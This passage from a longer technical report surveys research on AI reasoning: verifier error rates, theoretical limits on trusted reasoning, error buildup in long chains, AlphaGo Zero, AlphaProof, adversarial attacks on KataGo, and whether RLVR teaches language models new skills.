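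Adding verifiers helps much less when they share a blind spot. Suppose half of the wrong answers the first verifier accepts are so convincing that every other verifier accepts them too. Extra verifiers can then remove at most the other half. The table compares the share of accepted answers that are right in each case.

| Model's success rate | One verifier | Two independent verifiers | Any number with this blind spot |
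|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 99.6% | at most 92% |
| 1% | 34% | 96% | at most 50% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 71% | at most 9% |

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) applies this reasoning both to repeated runs of one verifier and to verifiers from the same family. It recommends measuring error rates on the model's own mistakes, because a verifier may catch random errors easily and still miss the ones the model tends to make. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) also reports that combining weak verifiers works better when their scores are less correlated. Even a varied set of verifiers does not solve every problem in training. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a verifier's errors tend to be correlated across several attempts at the same question. If it misjudges all the attempts in the same way, the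 model has nothing useful to compare.

Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to find. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that language models rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when stronger models had written them. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones carried an early mistake consistently through a well-organized argument. In the formula, f rises as the model improves, which could cancel part of the gain from a higher p. More encouragingly, when the models in *Hard2Verify* (2025) checked their own solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, they judged more of the steps correctly than they had written correctly.

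Formal proof largely removes the problem. A sound proof checker accepts no false proof, however hard a model searches for one, so f is effectively zero. Even if a model succeeds only once in a million attempts, each extra attempt raises the chance of finding a proof, and any accepted proof of the intended statement is correct.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Mathematical logic limits even a system that never makes a mistake. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title, which they define strictly:

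- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may decline to answer.
- A system is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate, for whatever reason.
- A system is human-level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem that a person can solve with a proof.

The proof adapts work by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing from the 1930s. Suppose for simplicity that the system, A, always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Someone writes a program, G, that sends A the question "Will G stop?" G then runs forever if A's answer is yes, and stops at once if it is anything else.

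An accurate A cannot reply that G will stop, because G would then run forever. Since A does not give that reply, G stops. A therefore cannot say that G runs forever either, and has to decline to answer. But anyone who trusts A can follow the same steps, conclude that G stops, and so solve a problem that A cannot.

The full proof also covers systems that answer partly at random. In that version, G receives a program and a written record of A examining it. If the record ends with A approving the program, G runs that program on the same input and returns a different result. If there were a record of A approving G itself, G would have to return something different from what it returns, so no such record can exist.

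Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding routes through networks. They also relax the requirement of perfect accuracy. For any system that always finishes and whose answers are probabilities within 0.25 of the truth, there is a program that stops at least 99% of the time but about which the system always declines to answer. Developers could teach A about G, but the improved system would have a new G.

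This result limits practical systems much less than its wording suggests. The system avoids error by declining to answer, and the proof guarantees that it must do so only on problems built around the system itself. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, though they add that general-purpose systems may well encounter programs that call them. The definition of "human-level" is also extremely demanding, because a system fails it by leaving a single problem unsolved. A system could outperform the best expert on every ordinary kind of problem in a field and still not meet the definition.

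People face similar limits. If someone asks Anna, "Will you answer no to this question?", she cannot truthfully say yes or no, but a friend who trusts her to be truthful can tell that she won't say no. The friend's advantage comes from not being the one who has to answer, rather than from reasoning better. Similarly, the people who solve G assume that A is accurate, and their proof fails if it isn't. The theorem does not prevent A from giving the conditional answer that G stops if A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people reason better than machines in general. John Lucas and Roger Penrose did argue this from Gödel's theorem, but critics reply that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound.

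The result matters most for guarantees of safety. One version shows that no accurate and trusted system can recognize every program that people can prove will never enter a state defined in advance as harmful. A developer who needs a verdict on every program will sometimes have to accept "don't know" as the answer.

### Errors in long chains of reasoning

Expert work often takes many steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If each step has a chance ε of going wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 5% error rate per step, this chance is 23% after 5 steps, 40% after 10 and 64% after 20.

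In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) proves that if no step's error rate exceeds ε, the chance of a wrong final answer is no higher than this formula gives. Supporting the pessimistic argument would require a proof that the chance is at least this high. Guo does prove a lower limit of similar form, but only for specially constructed worst cases. The formula is exact only if errors are independent and the model never corrects itself. Reasoning models sometimes detect a contradiction and go back. Errors may also cluster. If they all fell in the same 5% of attempts, the chain would fail 5% of the time, however long it was. The formula was accurate to within 5% in Guo's artificial tests, but those tasks had a fixed error rate at every step, so the result is little evidence of whether real models make errors in this way.

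Guo also argues that language models fail beyond a certain depth of reasoning, however they are trained, because their number of layers and their width limit how much information they can carry from step to step. The estimated limit was between 19 and 31 steps across twelve models, but these were small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2 13B. The derivation also seems to contain a mistake, because it starts from a capacity proportional to the model's width but then drops the width from the result. For a model with a width of 4,096, restoring that factor would make the theoretical limit thousands of times higher. The measurements may still describe a real weakness in those models, but they do not establish a permanent limit. For longer problems, Guo recommends handing the work to outside tools, such as a symbolic planner.

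Checking intermediate steps can stop errors from accumulating. In one of Guo's examples, a model answering a twelve-step legal question with a 3% error rate per step has a 31% chance of failure. If the model writes three candidates for each step and takes a majority vote, the theoretical limit on that chance falls to 3.2%. Guo reports a measured failure rate of about 4.7% and attributes the difference to candidates that share errors.

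*Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves a stronger result for verifiers that learn to judge each new step. With such a verifier, even a weak generator can produce fully correct chains with high probability. If a model proposes a correct next step only 30% of the time, its chance of getting 100 steps right unaided is practically zero. With a perfect verifier and up to 20 tries at each step, the chance is about 92%.

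Small flaws in the verifier also make long chains of reasoning unreliable. If the verifier accepts 2% of wrong steps and the model retries each step until one is accepted, about 95.5% of accepted steps are right, and the chance that all 100 are right is 1%. If it accepts 0.01% of wrong steps, that chance is about 98%. Long chains therefore need either a very strict verifier or a way to repair earlier steps.

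Guo's thesis compares two ways to train that verifier. Outcome supervision labels only the final answer as right or wrong, while process supervision labels every step. Guo finds that outcome supervision needs more examples by a factor that grows roughly as n / ln n, where n is the number of steps. This ratio is about 7 for 20 steps and 22 for 100. In an experiment on school competition mathematics, where solutions averaged about 14 steps, the measured factor was 4.8. The theory predicted 5.4, or 4.1 when adjusted for mistakes in the labels.

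The advantage exists only if models can reach the same final answers through different intermediate steps. Otherwise, the step labels add no information beyond the final answer. This condition probably holds for most serious reasoning. But the theorem covers only the number of examples, not the effort of labelling them, and labelling 20 steps may take an expert far longer than checking one result. It also assumes that somebody can label the steps correctly. The thesis's estimates of the absolute number of examples are too loose to be useful for large models, so only the ratio is useful.

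### The claim that intelligence is always specialized

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, argued in the 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that general intelligence does not exist and that every mind is adapted to particular problems, a particular body and a particular environment. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a related argument in a 2019 interview with Lex Fridman. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort its possible signals into two groups, and a brain could learn only a tiny fraction of them. LeCun argued that people think their own intelligence is general because they cannot imagine most of the problems they cannot solve.

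Chollet's essay relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, there are eight sequences of three binary digits, and any fixed rule for guessing the third digit from the first two will be right for exactly four of them.

The theorem's average gives equal weight to every possible problem, though, and most possible problems have no pattern. Experts work on problems that do have structure, and some methods are better than others at those. Genewein and colleagues' mathematical ranking of agents allows for this by giving more weight to simpler tasks. The theorem also applies to people as much as to machines. If human experts are specialists too, a machine can surpass them without being universal, by being better at the problems they work on. Neither Chollet nor LeCun rules this out. Chollet's essay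 argues against the idea of runaway self-improvement, and LeCun has often said that machines will eventually surpass people in every area where people are intelligent.

Developers could build a system that reasons better than the best human experts by adding one speciality at a time. DeepSeek-V4, for example, combines more than ten specialist models into one. But such a system also has to recognize which speciality a problem calls for. Suppose the best human expert in each field solves 80% of its problems, while a specialist model solves 90% in its own field and 40% elsewhere. The combined system will outperform the experts only if it picks the right specialist more than 80% of the time.

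Problems that cross fields are harder because, as experiments by Abreu and colleagues showed, a system can know the relevant facts from two specialities and still fail to combine them. Each new speciality also needs its own training, and probably a verifier good enough to guide it. Gains may accumulate quickly in mathematics and programming, but slowly or not at all in fields where nobody can check the answers well.

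## Training experiments in games and formal proof

Deliberate training has had its clearest successes in board games and formal proof, where the rules of the game or a proof checker settle every result without error. In 2017 DeepMind trained a Go program that was far stronger than any human player, and in 2024 its systems reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Go is now also used to test reliability, because researchers have found simple ways to beat programs that no professional can beat in ordinary play.

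### AlphaGo Zero

Go players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround more territory than their opponent. The first versions of AlphaGo learned from records of expert human games before they improved by playing against themselves. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned from the rules alone and started with random moves. It had three parts:

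- A neural network took a board position and produced a probability for each move, along with an estimate, v, of who would win.
- A tree search explored possible continuations. At each point it followed the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average estimate for the positions it had reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search had already tried it. The bonus shrinks with each try, so a move keeps attracting attention only if it leads to good positions.
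- In self-play, the program played both sides and used the search to choose every move, until the game ended and the rules determined the winner.

Training then adjusted the network to reduce the following quantity, plus a small penalty on large parameters:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, π is the search's probability for each move, and p is the network's. If the network estimates an outcome of 0.6, the first term is 2.56 if the player goes on to lose and 0.16 if the player wins. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. Because the search usually chose better moves than the network alone, the network had a stronger player to imitate. The improved network then made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

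AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, with about 0.4 seconds of computing time per move. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat the exact version of AlphaGo Lee that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, under the same match conditions. AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's AI chips (TPUs), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

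To find out what human games contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. This network was stronger at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

The 100–0 score exaggerates this effect, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same games, the newer type of network added about 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. A 600-point lead alone gives an expected score of 97%. AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, is a fairer comparison. It used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but also used human games and hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master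 89–11. Because the features also differed, the match does not isolate the effect of the human games, but AlphaGo Zero clearly exceeded human level without them.

The program needed search to reach this strength. The final program was rated 5,185, but its network alone, choosing the most probable move without looking ahead, was rated 3,055, slightly lower than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

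AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of moves and came to prefer some variations that professionals had not known. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, chains of threatened captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only late in its training.

The same method, under the name AlphaZero, then learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from their rules and beat programs that experts had refined for decades. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, self-play creates a natural curriculum in which examples progress from easy to hard. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the games are rarely hopeless or trivial.

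### AlphaProof

Mathematics has exact rules but no opponent. One model could set problems for another, but *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that the solver can stop improving, even though enough self-play should reach a superhuman level in Go and chess. The model that sets the problems gets the most reward when the solver succeeds at a certain rate, and it can achieve that rate with problems that teach the solver nothing. For example, a solver guessing the results of hidden coin tosses would be right about half the time, however long it trained.

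DeepMind's AlphaProof used problems written by people instead. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that a version of the company's language model Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing many versions of each and about 80 million formal statements in total. Some translations changed a problem's meaning, but this did little harm, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove any precise statement. For instance, if a translation of "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" left out "greater than 2", the statement would be false, but AlphaProof could still learn by disproving it.

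Unlike AlphaGo Zero's training, AlphaProof's began with human work. Its three-billion-parameter network first learned to predict code and mathematical text, and was then trained on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean's library. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the network received what remained to be proved and generated tactics, which are short commands that each carry out a step. Lean applied a tactic and returned the new state of the proof, and a tree search explored different sequences of tactics.

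AlphaProof lost one point for each tactic it used, so shorter proofs scored higher. When a proof split into several parts, only the longest part counted. A proof with parts of three and five tactics would score −5 rather than −8. This rule encouraged AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty. It learned from every proof or disproof that Lean accepted. This stage used about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days.

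As training went on, AlphaProof solved more competition problems that were not in its training data, and needed less search to solve them. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with far more search.

For the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaProof further after it had received the test problem. A language model wrote variants of the problem, such as simplifications and generalizations, and AlphaProof trained on these before trying the original again. The table gives the share of problems solved from past Olympiads, excluding geometry, and from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates.

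| Method | Average computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants raised both scores by about 15 percentage points or more compared with the longest search. However, the training used 50 TPU-days, a hundred times as much computing as the search's 12 TPU-hours, so some of the gain may come from the extra computing rather than the variants. With this training, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% of those in algebra, but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

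At the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point below the gold medal threshold. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the result that July, and AI systems scored higher at the 2025 and 2026 Olympiads.

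AlphaProof spent two to three days training on variants of each problem it solved, while contestants have nine hours for all six. The contestants are also gifted school students, not the best mathematicians. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that competition problems draw on a fixed stock of known concepts, while research mathematics also involves inventing new ones.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

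KataGo, a free Go program that learned mainly through self-play, like AlphaGo Zero, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat it. These programs played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use its network to predict its replies.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a second attacker against the protected version, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often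 detects the danger only one move before the capture.

More search helped KataGo only a little. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where it already plays well beyond the human level, KataGo lost 97% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

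The attacker plays badly and loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats every professional. A rating such as Elo gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent this circular pattern of wins.

People can also learn the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose. Other players have used the same approach to beat several other leading programs.

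KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version. After further training, however, the attacker won 47% against that version at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was causing the weakness. They estimated that the new program played as well as the best humans. New ring attacks succeeded against all three defences.

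| Defended program | Visits per move | Best ring attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the nine-round program, won 81% of games when that program used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. The defended programs learned to beat attacks they had already encountered, but failed against variations in the size or shape of the ring. Tseng and colleagues report that people find these variations no harder to defend against than the original.

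Self-play may be the cause, because the program's only opponent has the same blind spots, so neither side learns to exploit or defend them. Tseng and colleagues consider this likely, since changing the type of network did not help, but they did not test it directly.

Experiments in smaller games also suggest that a program can play well without being robust. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes two closely matched card-game programs whose results differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, though the researchers ran this test only once for each program. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examined Connect Four and Chomp, which are small enough for a computer to work out perfect play. AlphaZero's method produced strong players, but they still made decisive mistakes early in the game, when they had to preserve a winning position over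 many moves.

Changes to self-play might reduce the problem. *GARIP* (2026) tested a method that compares the learner with a running average of its past versions. The method made programs harder to exploit in small games where ordinary self-play tends to cycle through the same strategies, but it has not yet been combined with the kind of search AlphaZero uses.

KataGo received a very strong new network in April 2026, so the win rates from 2024 may not apply to the current program. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said that people could now beat the best programs by playing senseless moves on purpose, even after giving them nine stones. His remark, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), suggests that the weakness remains, but it does not come from a controlled test.

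A better-known result from July 2026 is weaker evidence of a blind spot. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reports that the leading Korean professional, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1, winning the last game by 11.5 points. But Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin won by avoiding fights and protecting this lead. The match shows that a great player can keep a large lead against KataGo, but it doesn't show that people have caught up with it.

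### What games and proofs have in common

Go and formal proof both have exact rules, trials that are easy to run and unambiguous results, but mistakes have different consequences in each. A bad move in Go cannot be taken back, and an opponent can look for positions that lead the system to make one. In formal proof, Lean rejects an invalid step, so the search can try another, and there is no opponent to exploit the solver's weaknesses. AlphaProof's weaknesses therefore leave problems unsolved, as in combinatorics, but do not produce false theorems.

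Medical trials are much slower than games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first run, about 19 per second. A health service that finished a thousand clinical trials a year would need 4,900 years to collect as many results. Doctors also cannot go back and treat the same patient with another drug to see whether it would have worked better. Similarly, a government cannot rerun a year with a different tax rate, and people disagree about which policy outcomes count as success. Philosophy has no agreed rule for deciding who has won an argument.

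Translating such questions into a formal language would not solve this. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* notes that nobody yet knows how to formalize an empirical claim, such as the claim that a drug target is promising, and that requiring a checkable format may exclude sound intuitions. The successes of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof are therefore strong evidence about training with a perfect verifier but little evidence about fields without one.

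The weakness in KataGo is relevant to those fields too. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before, although players had used the program since 2019 and a lost game is obvious. A similar weakness in a medical system could be much harder to notice, because patients recover or die for many reasons besides their treatment.

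## Training experiments on whether language models gain new reasoning

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, so everything it learned about Go came from training. A language model already has a great deal of human knowledge when reinforcement learning begins, so it is harder to tell what the training adds. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches a model new reasoning or mostly makes it more reliable at reasoning it could already do occasionally. If RLVR only improves reliability, new reasoning has to come from a better base model or some other method.

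The dispute is partly about what counts as new. A language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. Researchers therefore call an ability new if the model did not show it in some realistic number of attempts, but they choose different numbers.

### Base models catch up with more attempts

Yue and colleagues made an influential case for sharpening. They compared open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RLVR. The tests included six sets of mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to competitions, along with programming problems and problems with pictures. On some sets, each model had up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

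The trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models eventually overtook them on every mathematics set. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

The researchers also followed a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

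| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's accuracy, which matters more to most users than how many problems it can solve in 256 attempts. The loss in the last column was small at first. On an easier set, MATH500, 150 steps of training raised the share of problems solved in 256 attempts from 96.2% to 97.2%. RLVR hardly widened the range of problems a model could solve in these experiments, though it does not always narrow it.

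The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as their base models. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a group of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its base model solved all but one of these. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base model's results. After removing AIME problems that a model could easily guess, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest ones left. They found that the base model reasoned soundly on five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model on four of six.

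Yue and colleagues then calculated the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. These solutions were about as probable as the base model's most typical answers, which is what sharpening would produce. The test covered only two problems.

### Why unsolved problems teach the model nothing

Much of this pattern arises because a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, and makes 16 attempts each time the problem comes up in training. Each time, it has only a 1.6% chance of producing a success to learn from. Training therefore improves the model mainly on problems it already solves fairly often.

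Go programs don't have this problem because every game has a winner, even when both players move at random. A language model that chose its words at random would almost never write a correct proof, so it needs the habits it learned from human text. Yue and colleagues suggest that these habits also keep its attempts close to familiar kinds of reasoning.

RLVR can also make a model worse at problems it rarely solves. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is why the base models overtake the trained ones. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts, and training raises this to 90% for one problem but lowers it to 0.1% for the other. The model's average chance of solving a problem rises from 5% to 45% if it gets one attempt, but falls from almost 100% to 56% if it gets 128.

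A loss of variety is only part of the reason. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature until the trained model's answers were as varied as the base model's, the trained model did slightly better with many attempts but still worse than the base model.

### Going from no successes to complete success

A model can get past this obstacle if it receives credit for partial progress. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a row of coloured tapes. The factory can remove a tape from the front, add one to the back, and choose the robot's route based on the colour at the front. The researchers invented a programming language for describing the factories, so no model could have seen solutions in it.

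In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept only robots whose tapes contained a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A Qwen3 model with four billion parameters tried each of the 100 test puzzles 128 times. All 12,800 attempts failed, so its average success rate was probably no higher than about 1 in 4,000.

Ordinary RLVR, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress. The researchers then trained the model in two stages:

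- In the first stage, the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stopped, and it still almost never wrote a fully correct program.
- In the second stage, the researchers again rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs earned the reward. Then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

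The first stage was not enough because a program can pass many tests without solving the puzzle. For example, a factory that accepts every robot passes all the tests in which the robot should be accepted. But partial credit brought the model close enough to occasionally find complete solutions, which the second stage could then reinforce. Researchers call such a sudden improvement after a long delay "grokking".

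This is strong evidence that RLVR can sometimes teach a model to solve problems that were beyond its practical reach. It also suggests that a short training run could end before such a change appears, because almost nothing seemed to happen for hundreds of steps.

On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, however, partial credit only slightly raised the share of tests passed, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Training on easier puzzles can replace partial credit, but only some puzzles work. Practice at recognizing repeated patterns prepared the model for the puzzles above, but equally difficult practice at reading colours as binary numbers did not.

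Partial credit also requires a verifier that can measure progress. Software tests do this easily. A proof checker can confirm that part of a proof is valid, but this doesn't show whether that part helps prove the theorem. In medicine or law, experts may not agree on what counts as a half-right answer.

### Combining known skills

Much of the evidence that RLVR can teach a model something new is about combining skills. This matters for expert work because a hard proof often combines several known techniques.

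Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with operations on strings of letters, such as reversing or repeating them. They gave the operations meaningless names like "func_16" and taught a model what each one did. They then hid the definitions and asked for the results of combined operations, such as reversing "abc" and then repeating it, which gives "cbacba".

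Reinforcement learning on single operations did not teach the model to combine them. But when the training included problems that combined two operations, the model also improved at problems with more than two, which it had never seen in training. It also improved at Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, provided it had already learned the puzzle's basic skills.

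These experiments may also explain some of the evidence for sharpening. When Yuan and colleagues allowed more attempts, the untrained model caught up on problems with one operation and, to a lesser extent, on those with two, as base models had in the work of Yue and colleagues. The trained model kept a large lead on problems with three or more operations. A test made up mostly of problems the base model can already solve may therefore hide what a model has gained.

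The effect also occurs with ordinary problems, not just invented operations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary problems so that solving one required the answer to the other, and trained models on the pairs. The table compares their accuracy on chains of three problems with that of models trained on single problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
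|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Some combinations of skills are harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown puzzles and examined the structure of their solutions. The models first mastered solutions that split the work evenly, such as (a + b) × (c − d), and only later those in which each step depended on the one before. They generalized to puzzles with more numbers and to structures they had not seen in training, but they remained unreliable on some long chains.

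Reinforcement learning also seems to have an advantage over imitating correct answers. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same combined problems, the model did not generalize to longer problems. This is probably because imitation only makes successful attempts more likely, while reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found evidence for this explanation. They trained a model from scratch on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen and could check every step it wrote. During reinforcement learning, the model first became more accurate at single steps, then began to combine several steps into valid shortcuts, which it reused on other problems. A model trained to imitate its own successful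 attempts also tried many shortcuts, but many were invalid.

The same researchers then trained a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters to simplify logical circuits. After training, the model found short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before. The individual steps in those solutions were not new.

### What the model has to know beforehand

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a model needs to know before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine skills. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used biographies of invented people. The two skills were recalling facts from training and using facts given with the question. A question combining them might ask what the business partner of a company's new chief editor does for a living. The text given with the question names the editor, but the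 model has to remember who the partner is and what that person does.

A model trained only to imitate answers to questions that combined two skills got 90% right when the questions followed a familiar pattern, but only 18% when they involved a type of relationship absent from its training questions. Reinforcement learning led to much better results on new patterns, but only if the model had first learned each skill separately.

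In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic with eleven arbitrarily named numbers. When they first taught the model only to solve separate problems, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems brought no improvement. When the earlier training also included some chains of two, the same reinforcement learning helped substantially.

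Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues. The difficulty of the first combined problems may explain the conflict. Yuan's team included combinations of just two operations in the reinforcement learning, while the chains in the newer experiment started at three problems. A model that almost never completes a chain of three by itself has almost no successes to learn from.

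Ma and Anand (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, which tested models of up to 32 billion parameters. In their programming tasks, models learned to combine skills from earlier training on examples, and reinforcement learning maintained that ability but did not extend it to longer combinations. A handful of examples was enough to teach the ability if the model could not solve them by a shortcut, but ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not help. The kind of examples a model sees before reinforcement learning may therefore matter more than the number.

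Another part of *Select and Improve* shows how much a model can gain by choosing between known methods. In some problems, the model had to find the result of several steps of arithmetic, which is easiest working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest working backwards. The researchers taught one model to work forwards, another to work backwards, and a third to use either method, regardless of the problem. They then used reinforcement learning on longer problems.

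| Methods the model learned first | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could already use both methods quickly learned when to use each. The other two never learned the method they lacked, even though it would have solved the problems they kept failing. If larger models behave the same way, variety in the training data used before RLVR may be as important as RLVR itself.

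### How small improvements produce a new ability

Wang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two sides of the dispute, based on how errors build up over many steps. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time will solve a five-step problem only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, it will solve the problem 17% of the time. The training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now sometimes solve problems it almost always failed before.

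Their experiment used four invented systems of symbols, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had never solved in 128 attempts, it later solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. The average success rate on these was about 60%.

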